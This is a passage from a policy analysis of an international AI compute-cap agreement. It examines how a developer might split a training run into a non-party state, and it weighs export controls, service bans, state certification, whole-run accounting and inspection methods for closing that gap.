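Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold is equal to about 758 H100s. The node in N would be at a quarter of the threshold, and the two nodes together would still be below it. At the speed assumed in the example, a company with 758 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, so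 the American threshold would be much too high for an agreement with that cap.

The rule covers split sites by adding up the compute that a customer receives across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and work as one. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the customer's work among several connected buildings.

A compute agreement could borrow the idea of a condition that stays with the chip. Parties would sell chips to N's cloud firms only if the firms agreed to report any training they did for developers in party states. This would cover the rental variant and give the parties' inspectors a figure for the FLOP performed in N, which they cannot get from the node in P.

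The weakness is that N's cloud firms would have to obey a rule that their own government had never accepted. The United States threatens import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports against countries that tolerate evasion. That threat works on a country that wants more American chips. Under Article VI, parties would already refuse to sell N chips, so they would have little left to withhold. Drafters may have to choose between denying chips to non-parties and using chip sales to control what non-parties do with the chips.

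The American rules also differ from a compute agreement in which companies they restrict. The November rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. But it exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, as long as the exporter files certain reports. In the case of P and N, a party's own developer places compute abroad, and an exemption for home companies would let it do so.

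The United States has also relaxed some of its controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips going to China with a case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Under Article VI, a party could not relax the presumption alone, because the Technical Body authorises transfers and either the United States or China could veto the body's decisions.

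### A ban on buying compute in non-parties

P could instead forbid its developers to buy computing services in non-parties. This would directly address the rental variant, and P could enforce it without N's help. Renting 195 chips for 90 days amounts to 421,200 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $1.3 million, and an auditor in P would have a good chance of finding it in the developer's accounts.

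A service ban spares the regulator from measuring anything in N, including how many FLOP the rented chips performed. The regulator needs to show only that the developer bought the service. But the ban would also stop runs that the cap allows. If P's developer planned a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and wanted to do 40% of it in N, the purchase would be illegal even though the whole run would be below the cap.

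Developers also rent chips abroad for purposes other than training, such as answering questions from users in N. A ban that covered only training would still allow this, but the regulator would have to find out what the rented chips had been used for. The American rule makes a similar exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Such exceptions are reasonable, but each gives developers another way to pass off a forbidden purchase as a permitted one.

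A ban on buying compute in a non-party would be too narrow, because P's agency would be using its own chips and a subsidiary might let its parent use chips for free. A ban on obtaining or using compute in a non-party would cover all four variants. It would also have to cover indirect purchases, because a developer could pay a consultancy in another party state to have the work done in N. The iFlyTek case shows that companies use such intermediaries.

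The cost of a ban depends on the cap. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so the chips in N need only about 137 kilowatts, and a developer in P would rarely have to go abroad to find that much power. With a much higher cap, developers would want far larger sites and might wait years for a grid connection at home. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its value. A ban that kept developers out of a non-party with spare power could cause losses of about that size.

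Under the ban, N's cloud firms would lose their customers in every party state, which would not happen with chip denial alone. That would give the firms a reason to want their government to join, much as companies outside the chemical weapons treaty had a reason to want theirs to join when the treaty's parties refused to buy certain chemicals from them.

### Certifying whole states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a wider system. A new international organisation would certify that states, rather than individual companies or models, meet agreed standards for overseeing AI. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and restrict exports of specialised hardware to those states. The organisation could make both measures a condition of certification.

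This would put more pressure on N than a chip ban would. N may already have all the chips it needs for hosting, but it probably also exports software or machinery, and those exports would be at risk if their makers used uncertified AI. It could also pressure P. If the standards required each state to regulate its developers' training abroad, P would risk losing its own certification, and some of its trade, by ignoring the run in N. Article VI contains no comparable penalty for a party whose developers rent chips elsewhere.

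The difficulty is deciding where a model comes from. The developer in the example has its seat in P, a certified state, but did 40% of the training in N. If customs officers looked only at the developer's seat, the model would count as certified. To judge by where the training took place, they would need records of the whole run, the same evidence a run-based count requires. Goods made with the model would be even harder to judge. A machine part that an engineer designed with an AI system looks like any other part, and the ozone treaty's parties gave up on a similar rule for circuit boards.

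The United States briefly had a system with some of these features. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave a list of countries easier access to chips, including South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. According to Hogan Lovells, for certain transactions the final recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside those countries, even by renting them out over the internet. For orders equivalent to more than about 16,000 H100s, the agency had to receive the certificate before the chips were shipped.

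That certificate dealt with compute leaving the trusted group, whereas P's developer brings compute in from outside. The rule also placed export controls on the parameters of some AI models, which could have mattered for a run like P's because the developer has to send the current version of the model to N. But the agency never enforced the rule and formally rescinded all of it, including the controls on parameters, in November 2026. Morrison Foerster attributes part of the opposition to American partners and allies, who objected to the rule's effects on them. A system that ranks countries is likely to draw such objections even from countries that rank fairly well.

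The table compares the measures, assuming that drafters wrote each one to apply to private companies as well as governments.

| Measure | New chips sent to N for the run | Chips that P's side already owns in N | Chips rented from a cloud firm in N | Chips that N makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of chips and equipment (Article VI) | Stops lawful shipments | No effect | No effect | Slows production |
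| Conditions on the use of exported chips (American model) | Covered | Covered if the condition reaches earlier exports | Covered if the cloud firm's chips came from parties | No effect |
| Ban on obtaining or using compute in non-parties | Use banned | Use banned | Use banned | Use by P's developer banned |
| Certification of states | Exports restricted | Covered if P's certification depends on its rules for training abroad | Covered on the same condition | N's AI-based exports restricted |

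### The costs of denial and the risk of home-made chips

Chip makers would bear much of the cost of barring transfers to non-parties. Their American trade association, SIA (2024), reported that China accounted for 31% of the world's semiconductor sales in 2022 and 35% of American companies' sales. It argued that American companies need this revenue to keep their technological lead. The association has an obvious interest in the matter, and its figures include chips for phones, cars and washing machines. The figures also overstate what the industry would lose under an agreement between the United States and China, because Chinese buyers could still purchase chips under monitoring. An agreement that left China out could cost the industry much more.

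A more serious objection is that denying chips to non-parties encourages them to make their own, which the parties could neither track nor put conditions on. American controls on China provide some support for this. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the 2023 controls, describes them as a bet that time was on America's side, even as China and others tried to replace American technology faster. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that the American controls had been meant to hold China at a much less advanced level.

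CSIS also found that the American government had underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The same method would work for N. If its own chips ran at a quarter of the speed of an H100, it would need about 780 of them instead of 195. They would use more power and waste more time exchanging data, but 780 chips is still a small installation.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would make it hard for most non-parties to produce their own AI chips. China, which already has a domestic supply chain for these chips, would be a founding member, and its factories would be monitored. Most other states would have to start almost from nothing, without ASML's machines or other equipment from the parties. A state that joined, built factories and then withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its chip-making equipment and large clusters.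 Non-parties could also continue renting monitored chips located in member states for permitted work, so their companies would have less need for chips of their own.

The reply is convincing if both the United States and China join. Few other countries would spend many billions of dollars building a modern chip industry just to avoid monitoring, and those that tried would need years. The reply is much weaker if China does not join. Barring transfers would then give more business to existing chip makers outside the agreement, which could sell N whatever the parties refused to supply.

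## What would a rule charging the whole run to the party have to contain?

Even a strict ban on chip transfers would leave P's developer free to use chips already in N. The parties could instead count the whole run against P's cap, but none of the drafts contains everything such a rule would need. The six-part version below combines ideas from the drafts, the law of state responsibility and the older arms treaties, and no government or research group has proposed it.

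1. A training run is all the computation that shapes the parameters of one model, wherever it takes place.
2. A party directs a run if the party, or anyone under its authority, decides the code and data, or pays for most of the run and controls the finished model.
3. Before the run starts, the developer declares every node, including nodes in non-parties.
4. The full total counts against the cap of every party that directs the run.
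5. Each run has a single entry in a common register, however many parties direct it.
6. If a party cannot account for part of a run, inspectors estimate that part and add it to the total.

### One model, one run

The first part works backward from the finished model to the computation that produced its parameters. In the example, that includes the work at both nodes and every merge between them.

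Models that someone else trained are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If all of that compute counted, a developer in P that trained the model even slightly further would exceed the cap. Their draft avoids this by setting a separate limit on further training of models that predate the agreement. For newer models, all earlier training should count. Otherwise, a friendly laboratory in N could train a model up to the cap and sell it to P's developer, which could then train it further with a new allowance.

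Some computation shapes a model without adjusting its parameters. Suppose the node in N uses an existing model with 250 billion parameters to write 2 trillion tokens of training text. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 10^24 FLOP, as much as the entire cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical controls, lists distillation (training one model on another's output) among the ways around a compute threshold. The rule should count the computation used to write text that the developer had a model produce for this run, but not the computation behind machine-written text that the developer found on the web, because nobody could work out how much that took.

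### Who directs the run

The legal control tests determine whether a state controls a company, while the second part of the rule concerns whether the company controls the run, which is usually much easier to prove. The table shows how the second part applies to the example and to four other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides the code and data? | Who pays for most of it? | Who controls the model? | Does P direct the run? |
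|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run in the example | P's developer | P's developer | P's developer | Yes |
| A laboratory in N trains a model to order for a company in P | Laboratory in N | Company in P | Company in P | Yes |
| An institute in P designs a run for a laboratory in N | Institute in P | Laboratory in N | Laboratory in N | Yes |
| Investors in P own 20% of a laboratory in N | Laboratory in N | Owners in N | Laboratory in N | No |
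| A firm in N rents chips in P for its own model | Firm in N | Firm in N | Firm in N | No, but the chips in P stay under inspection |

Who chooses the code and data matters most, because whoever does so also decides the size of the run. But a developer could have its subsidiary in N formally approve the code. The second half of the test covers this case, since the parent would still pay for the run and control the result. It requires both payment and control to exclude ordinary investors and customers who buy access to a finished model. "Controls" is better than "receives" because P's developer might leave the model on servers in N and use it from there.

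Companies could evade a rule that depends on who paid for "most of the run". Two companies in P could each pay 30% and claim that neither had paid for most of it, so the rule should add together all the money from P. Panda (2026) calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)" in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what AI policy can learn from nuclear verification.

### Declaring the nodes abroad

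For each node, the developer would declare the host state, the owner, the number and type of chips, the dates and the expected FLOP. The rule should set no minimum node size, or the developer could spread N's 195 chips over many small sites and declare none of them.

The run in the example could start and finish between two of the 90-day updates to P's chip register, so a better place for the list of nodes is the report on each large run, which Scher and colleagues require before the run begins. The Technical Body can already ask for any additional documents about a run, so it could demand the list without an amendment.

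N might object that P's developer was telling foreign governments the location of a data centre on N's soil. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar worry in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how states could check each other's large AI projects. They consider the location of chips much less sensitive than what the chips are computing, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

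But those two governments had agreed to do so, and N has not. N would also have good reason to worry, because the draft by Scher and colleagues claims a right to destroy AI hardware in non-party states as a last resort. The Technical Body could keep the exact address sealed unless a dispute arose. The draft would need an exception for this, since it requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. The parties could also promise not to attack a declared node while it worked on an approved run.

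N could still forbid its cloud firms to release the information. P's developer would then have to use compute in another country. N would lose some business but would have no new legal duty.

The declaration would also burden companies that use foreign cloud services for ordinary purposes, but only slightly if the duty began at 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's reporting duty begins. A company that adapts a model of 8 billion parameters to its own documents, using a billion tokens, needs about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.5% of that threshold. Answering customers' questions with a finished model is not training. Unlike a ban on buying foreign computing services, the rule would let developers do part of a permitted run in N. It would probably harm small cloud firms in N, which may not have the staff to produce the records that customers in P would need.

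### The full total or a share

P could accept that this is a single run and still argue that P should answer for only part of it. The next table shows three ways to charge a run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, both when P directs it alone and when P and Q direct it jointly. The three nodes are the same as in the earlier two-party example.

| Method | P directs alone | P and Q direct jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Full total for every directing party | 1.5 × 10^24: over | 1.5 × 10^24 each: both over |
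| Share computed on the party's own territory | 9 × 10^23: within | 4.5 × 10^23 each: both within |
| Equal share for each directing party | 1.5 × 10^24: over | 7.5 × 10^23 each: both within |

Charging each party for the compute in its territory is the same as the territorial count. Dividing the run equally among the parties behind it gives the right answer when P acts alone, but it lets a group of parties train a larger model than any of them could train separately. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP per party, two parties could use 2 × 10^24 FLOP and ten could use 10^25. Dividing the run by payment has the same defect. The cap exists because of what a large model might do, which does not depend on how many governments back it, so charging each party the full total is better.

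Full charging counts a run twice when two parties, P and Q, conduct it jointly. This is harmless under a cap on each run, because nobody adds P's figure to Q's. It would matter if the agreement also gave each party a yearly allowance for approved training. If P and Q jointly trained an approved model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and each had to deduct the full amount, their allowances would shrink by a total of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the compute they used.

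A single entry in the register solves this. The Technical Body would compare the run's total compute with the cap once, then divide that total between the two allowances in proportion to what each party paid. If P paid three quarters of the cost, P would use 6 × 10^23 of its allowance and Q would use 2 × 10^23. If the total were over the cap, both parties would still be in breach.

A government with large AI companies might refuse to join on these terms, since a territorial count would let those companies keep training large models abroad. This objection is serious because the agreement needs such governments most. But the other parties would get very little from a member that joined on territorial terms. As Baker and colleagues point out, states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. The United States and China would each have to give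 up training abroad in exchange for the same promise from the other. States without large developers would give up almost nothing.

### What inspectors can establish from P

A count of the whole run is useful only if someone can check it. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. Baker and colleagues examine methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The run in the example uses 488 chips, and methods based on samples and estimates may not distinguish a violation that small from random error. Such methods would work better under a much higher cap.

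Suppose P's developer hides the node in N and declares a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors can read the number of parameters from the model file. If the developer has handed over all 5 trillion tokens, they can calculate that the run took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and that the declaration is false. A careful developer would instead hand over only the 3 trillion tokens that the home node processed. The figures would then agree with each other and with the capacity of P's 293 chips.

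The model might still seem too good for its declared training. Baker and colleagues include scaling laws, which predict a model's average error from its parameters and training tokens, among the possible checks. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, the predicted error for a model with 50 billion parameters is about 1.92 after 3 trillion tokens and 1.90 after 5 trillion. Better data could easily account for that difference, which is less than 1%. If the developer had done only a tenth of the training at home, the difference would be about 5%, which is more suspicious. Baker and colleagues warn that scaling laws are imprecise and may hold only for certain kinds of model.

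Rerunning parts of the training is a stronger test. Developers regularly save copies of the parameters during a run, called checkpoints, and the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Technical Body ask for them. Inspectors would choose two neighbouring checkpoints, load the earlier one, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the later one. If N's hidden updates had been merged in between the two, the results would not match.

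But the inspectors have to choose the right segments. If 50 of 1,000 segments include a merge, a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10 do, the chance falls to about 18%. Baker and colleagues describe the same weakness when a developer joins the records of different runs, and they recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the parameters.

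A developer could also try to make the rerun succeed. It could hide N's updates in the training data and write code that copies them into the model, so inspectors would have to check that the code performs ordinary training. Or it could start the declared run from a model that N had already trained. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring random starting values that they can verify. Baker and colleagues caution that researchers have done few experiments on these defences and that someone may find new ways to cheat. Some defences also do not suit reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own training data as it learns, because nobody can fix the order of that data in advance.

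Even a perfect rerun would not reveal failed attempts. If the developer used N to train twenty trial versions and discarded them all, the final model would contain no trace of that work. Scher and colleagues' definition includes large searches of this kind, so inspectors would need other evidence of them.

Reruns are more useful when the developer is honest about the work done in N. P's developer directs the run, so it has the code, data and checkpoints for N's share as well as its own. Inspectors could therefore repeat samples of N's work on chips in P, without entering N. Rerunning 1% of the whole run would take 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or between four and five days on 100 H100s at the speed assumed in the example. The chips should be the same type as N's, since different hardware gives slightly different results. If the samples matched and the starting values were random, inspectors would have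 good evidence that the declared work produced the model.

They would also need a computer centre that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A chip that keeps a tamper-proof count of its own operations might avoid this need. Ansari cites an estimate that such a meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

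Network records could reveal the link to N but not the amount of computation there, because an update is the same size whether N's chips spent an hour on it or a week. The traffic also would not stand out at a data centre. A full copy of 50 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 100 gigabytes. If the nodes merged 500 times, each would send about 50 terabytes over 90 days, an average of roughly 51 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections.

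Payment records are better evidence of how much compute was used. Cloud firms already record the type of chip and the hours of use for billing, and Ansari rates this as a method that governments could use now. The main weakness is that each firm sees only its own part of a customer's use, and nobody adds up the total across firms. Koopmanschap and Barten found financial intelligence in only two of the eight proposals they compared, and reruns in three.

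In the rental variant, the developer's bill would show 421,200 chip-hours. In that time, H100s would perform 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at their theoretical peak, or the 6 × 10^23 assumed in the example at 40% of peak. P has only 10^23 left under the cap after the work at home, so it would be within the limit only if N's chips had averaged less than 7% of their peak. Baker and colleagues report that use can range from below 1% to around 90%, so the bill alone would not prove that P had exceeded the cap, but the developer would need to explain why it paid for 195 chips and left them almost idle for three months.

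If P's agency or company owned the node, it would get no such bill. Inspectors could look instead for the chip purchase and for payments for about 295,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A subsidiary would have its own books in N, but the parent's accounts in P should show the money it sent the subsidiary.

Staff could explain records that inspectors did not understand, or tell them about a node that appeared in no record. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes are simple enough to use soon, but say their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A run on 488 chips might need only a few people.

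The draft by Scher and colleagues protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, so an engineer at N's cloud firm could report the run and receive asylum in a party state. But N would have no duty to leave the engineer's colleagues or relatives alone.

### Inspection with N's consent

N might let inspectors in without joining the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan as a precedent, which they describe as outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has repeatedly said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors check its nuclear facilities under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan under a compute agreement because of its chip factories.

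The same form could work for a host state, with N, P and the Technical Body signing an agreement that covers only the nodes P's developers use. Inspectors could count the chips, measure their power use and read the operating records during the run. N would not have to cap its own developers or open any other data centre to inspectors. The condition in Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly limited.

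Taiwan is a favourable case, however, because it wanted to show that it accepted the treaty's principles and it depends on the United States for its security. N may have neither motive. The parties could give N a reason to sign by allowing their developers to place large nodes only in states that had signed such an agreement. That would work only if N's cloud firms needed customers from party states.

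If N's government refused, the cloud firm there might still agree in its contract with P's developer to let a private auditor read the meters. Foreign officials would need N's permission to inspect the site, but a private auditor might not, unless N's law forbade the audit. The audit would be weaker than an official inspection because the developer would pay the auditor. The Technical Body could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor.

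### When part of the run stays unexplained

Suppose inspectors find the bill from N, but the developer has no operating records and N will not provide any. If the accuser had to prove exactly how many FLOP N performed, P could benefit from its developer's missing records. The burden of proof should therefore shift to P, but only once inspectors have found specific evidence, such as a bill, a link to an undeclared site or a segment they could not reproduce, and not on the basis of a rumour from a rival government.

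P would then have a chance to explain. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. Baker and colleagues suggest further steps if the findings are ambiguous, from a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the chips or a partial penalty.

If P still could not account for the work in N, inspectors would have to estimate it. The harshest method is to assume that N's chips ran at peak speed throughout, which would put P's run at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the true total. This method would also put some lawful runs over the cap. Suppose a developer does a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP with 40% of the work in N. The 195 chips there would need about 48 days, in which they could have performed 8 × 10^23 FLOP at peak speed. Adding the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP done at home gives an estimate of 1.28 × 10^24, so an honest developer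 with poor records would be judged over the cap.

Panda argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. A fairer method is to assume that N's chips worked at the same rate as P's, which inspectors can measure. In the example, this gives the correct total for both runs. Inspectors could use a higher rate if they had evidence for it, or if P's developer had the records and refused to hand them over.

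The rule should treat a party that refuses to provide records differently from one that has lost them. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal a separate procedural violation. A procedural violation is better when records are merely missing, because the other parties could penalise P without claiming to know that it had exceeded the cap.

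P's developer chose N and could have asked about the records before starting, so P has a weak case for blaming N's secrecy laws. The rule is fair if developers know in advance that they will have to account for every node.

The presumption would be most effective before a run began. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could probably block a formal finding against itself, but neither could start a large run without approval from the other's inspectors. If inspectors had to refuse any run with an unexplained node, P would have to supply the evidence to get approval, and its council veto would not help. The parties would still need the presumption for runs they discovered later, because a developer could avoid this check by concealing the node from the start.

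### A developer that moves to N

P's developer could try to escape the whole rule by moving its headquarters to N. But P would still direct the run if the developer's researchers still wrote the code in P, or if a parent company in P still paid for the run and controlled the model. The developer would have to move its decisions, and either its funding or its control of the model, out of P. P would then no longer direct the run, so the rule would not charge any of it to P.

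Such a move is feasible for a small run. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. They quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. At the 2025 price they give, the 488 chips in the example would cost about $15 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be far harder to move because few non-parties could host it, so the objection is strongest against a low cap.

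The parties could make moving slower and less attractive. P could keep its rules in force for two years after a developer left, at least for runs that the developer had planned in P. It could enforce them against any property or staff that remained, though it would have less power to do so as the company moved them out. P could also require a licence before anyone sent training code or an unfinished model to the new company. American export law already treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States. Finally, P could make it a crime for its citizens to work on a run above the cap anywhere in the world, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for chemical weapons. The law should cover only people who knew the size of the run, or it would threaten researchers who had simply taken a job abroad.

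Paying researchers may work better than punishing them. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite it as a model for AI researchers who lose their jobs because of an agreement. P could pay these researchers to do permitted research at home, but it would have to compete with N, which might offer a great deal if it hoped to become a centre of AI development.

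A government that feared losing its best companies might also decide not to join. Companies are less likely to leave if most of the attractive places to build are already in the agreement, so P might join only if those states do. Developers could still leave during the negotiations, before P had any duty to stop them. The parties could respond only with the measures they could use against any other developer in N, such as refusing to sell it chips or barring its models from their markets.
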